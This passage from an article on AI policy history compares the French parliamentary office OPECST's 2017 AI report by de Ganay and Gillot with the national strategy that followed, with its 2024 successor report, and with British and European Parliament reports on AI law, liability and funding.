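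At an OPECST hearing in September 2019, Procaccia recalled that several of the Office's members had thought the subject too theoretical and futuristic when de Ganay and Gillot took it up. At the same hearing Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated the national strategy, said that the preparatory work of 2017 had helped France move quickly, even though it led to no decisions at the time.

Pailhès also made the most specific link between a proposal and a policy. The government had decided to aim its "Grands défis", a set of large innovation projects, at societal problems, and he noted that the Office's March 2017 report had mentioned this approach. The first two projects concerned medical diagnosis and the certification of AI systems. His remark shows that officials knew of the proposal, but not that it influenced their decision.

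For most of the other proposals there is only a resemblance:

| What de Ganay and Gillot proposed | Where things stood in September 2019 |
|---|---|
| Long-term public money for research | About €700 million for research, within a €1.5 billion plan for 2018–2022 |
| One to three centres of excellence | Four institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse |
| Large national datasets | A health-data platform with about €80 million |
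| A national ethics institute | A pilot committee in preparation under the existing bioethics committee |
| Computing for all pupils | A compulsory course in the first year of upper secondary school and a specialist option in the next two |
| Retraining | Still at the stage of diagnosis |
| An "Airbus" of AI | No agreed definition |

The institutes more closely match Villani's report, which recommended four to six of them. Pailhès traced the ethics committee to several reports and the school courses to a general reform of the lycée. The number of master's degrees in AI had risen from about 18 in 2015 to 35 in 2018. He attributed this increase to students, universities and employers.

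The research budget was roughly €140 million a year, more from the state alone than Braunschweig had asked of the public and private sectors together. Braunschweig now coordinated the research programme at Inria. Yet the sums were small next to those abroad. Pailhès cited an estimate of 13.5 billion dollars over three years for the Chinese government. The new French research chairs were worth between €250,000 and €1 million each, while the most prominent researchers could expect 5 to 20 million in North America. De Ganay, who was present, complained that Chinese and American companies were still capturing young French talent.

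OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024) covers a hearing with the two heads of a new government commission on AI, which had called for about €5 billion of public investment a year for five years.

### What the Office kept in 2024

De Ganay and Gillot had asked the Office to keep following AI in 2017 and 2018, but its next full report on the subject came only in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. The Office presented it as an extension of the work begun in 2017. Much like the 2017 report, the new one, by Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, covers the history of AI and its place in science fiction. It also emphasizes training for pupils, workers and the public, and public research that does not concentrate on a single technique.

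The international part is much larger. Sabatou and colleagues compare France's strategy with those of 17 other countries or regions and examine about ten projects for governing AI worldwide. They addressed five of their 18 recommendations to the AI summit that Paris was to host in February 2025, including one to put global governance under a single international organisation. The members who found the 2017 proposals too French had wanted this.

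### London and Strasbourg

Other parliaments were working on the same questions. The House of Commons science and technology committee had published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* in October 2016. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil-law rules for robotics, based on Delvaux's draft, and a House of Lords committee followed in April 2018 with *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*

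| | De Ganay and Gillot | House of Commons committee | European Parliament | House of Lords committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Not urgent; no heavy constraint on research | Too early for sector-wide rules | Asked the European Commission to propose a law on robotics | No general AI law for the time being |
| Liability | Several existing regimes could apply | Raised the question without settling it | Strict liability or a risk-management approach, with compulsory insurance | Law Commission to check whether existing law is adequate |
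| Standing body | National ethics institute | Commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute | Possible European agency | Support for bodies the government was already setting up |
| Research money | More for public basic research | National strategy with government funding | Stronger European and national funding | More doctoral places and a growth fund for small firms |
| Superintelligence | Near-term arrival a fantasy, long term uncertain | No recommendation | Possible in the long term | No recommendation |

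The French rapporteurs' position on legislation was close to that of the two British committees. De Ganay used the reports from the English-speaking world, which recommended no legislation, to support his view that there was no gaping legal void. He thought less of Delvaux's work, which he described to the Office as a compromise and not a set of proposals. That description is hard to defend on legal matters, where members of the European Parliament had asked for much more than he had, including compulsory insurance and a possible agency. But they dropped Delvaux's suggestion of a tax on robots, so their final position on that subject was closer to de Ganay's than to Gillot's.

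De Ganay and Gillot wanted any constraint on research to be European or international if possible. The European Commission's staff had disappointed them, but by September 2019, as Pailhès told the Office, the Commission's incoming president had promised to start work on an AI law in her first hundred days.
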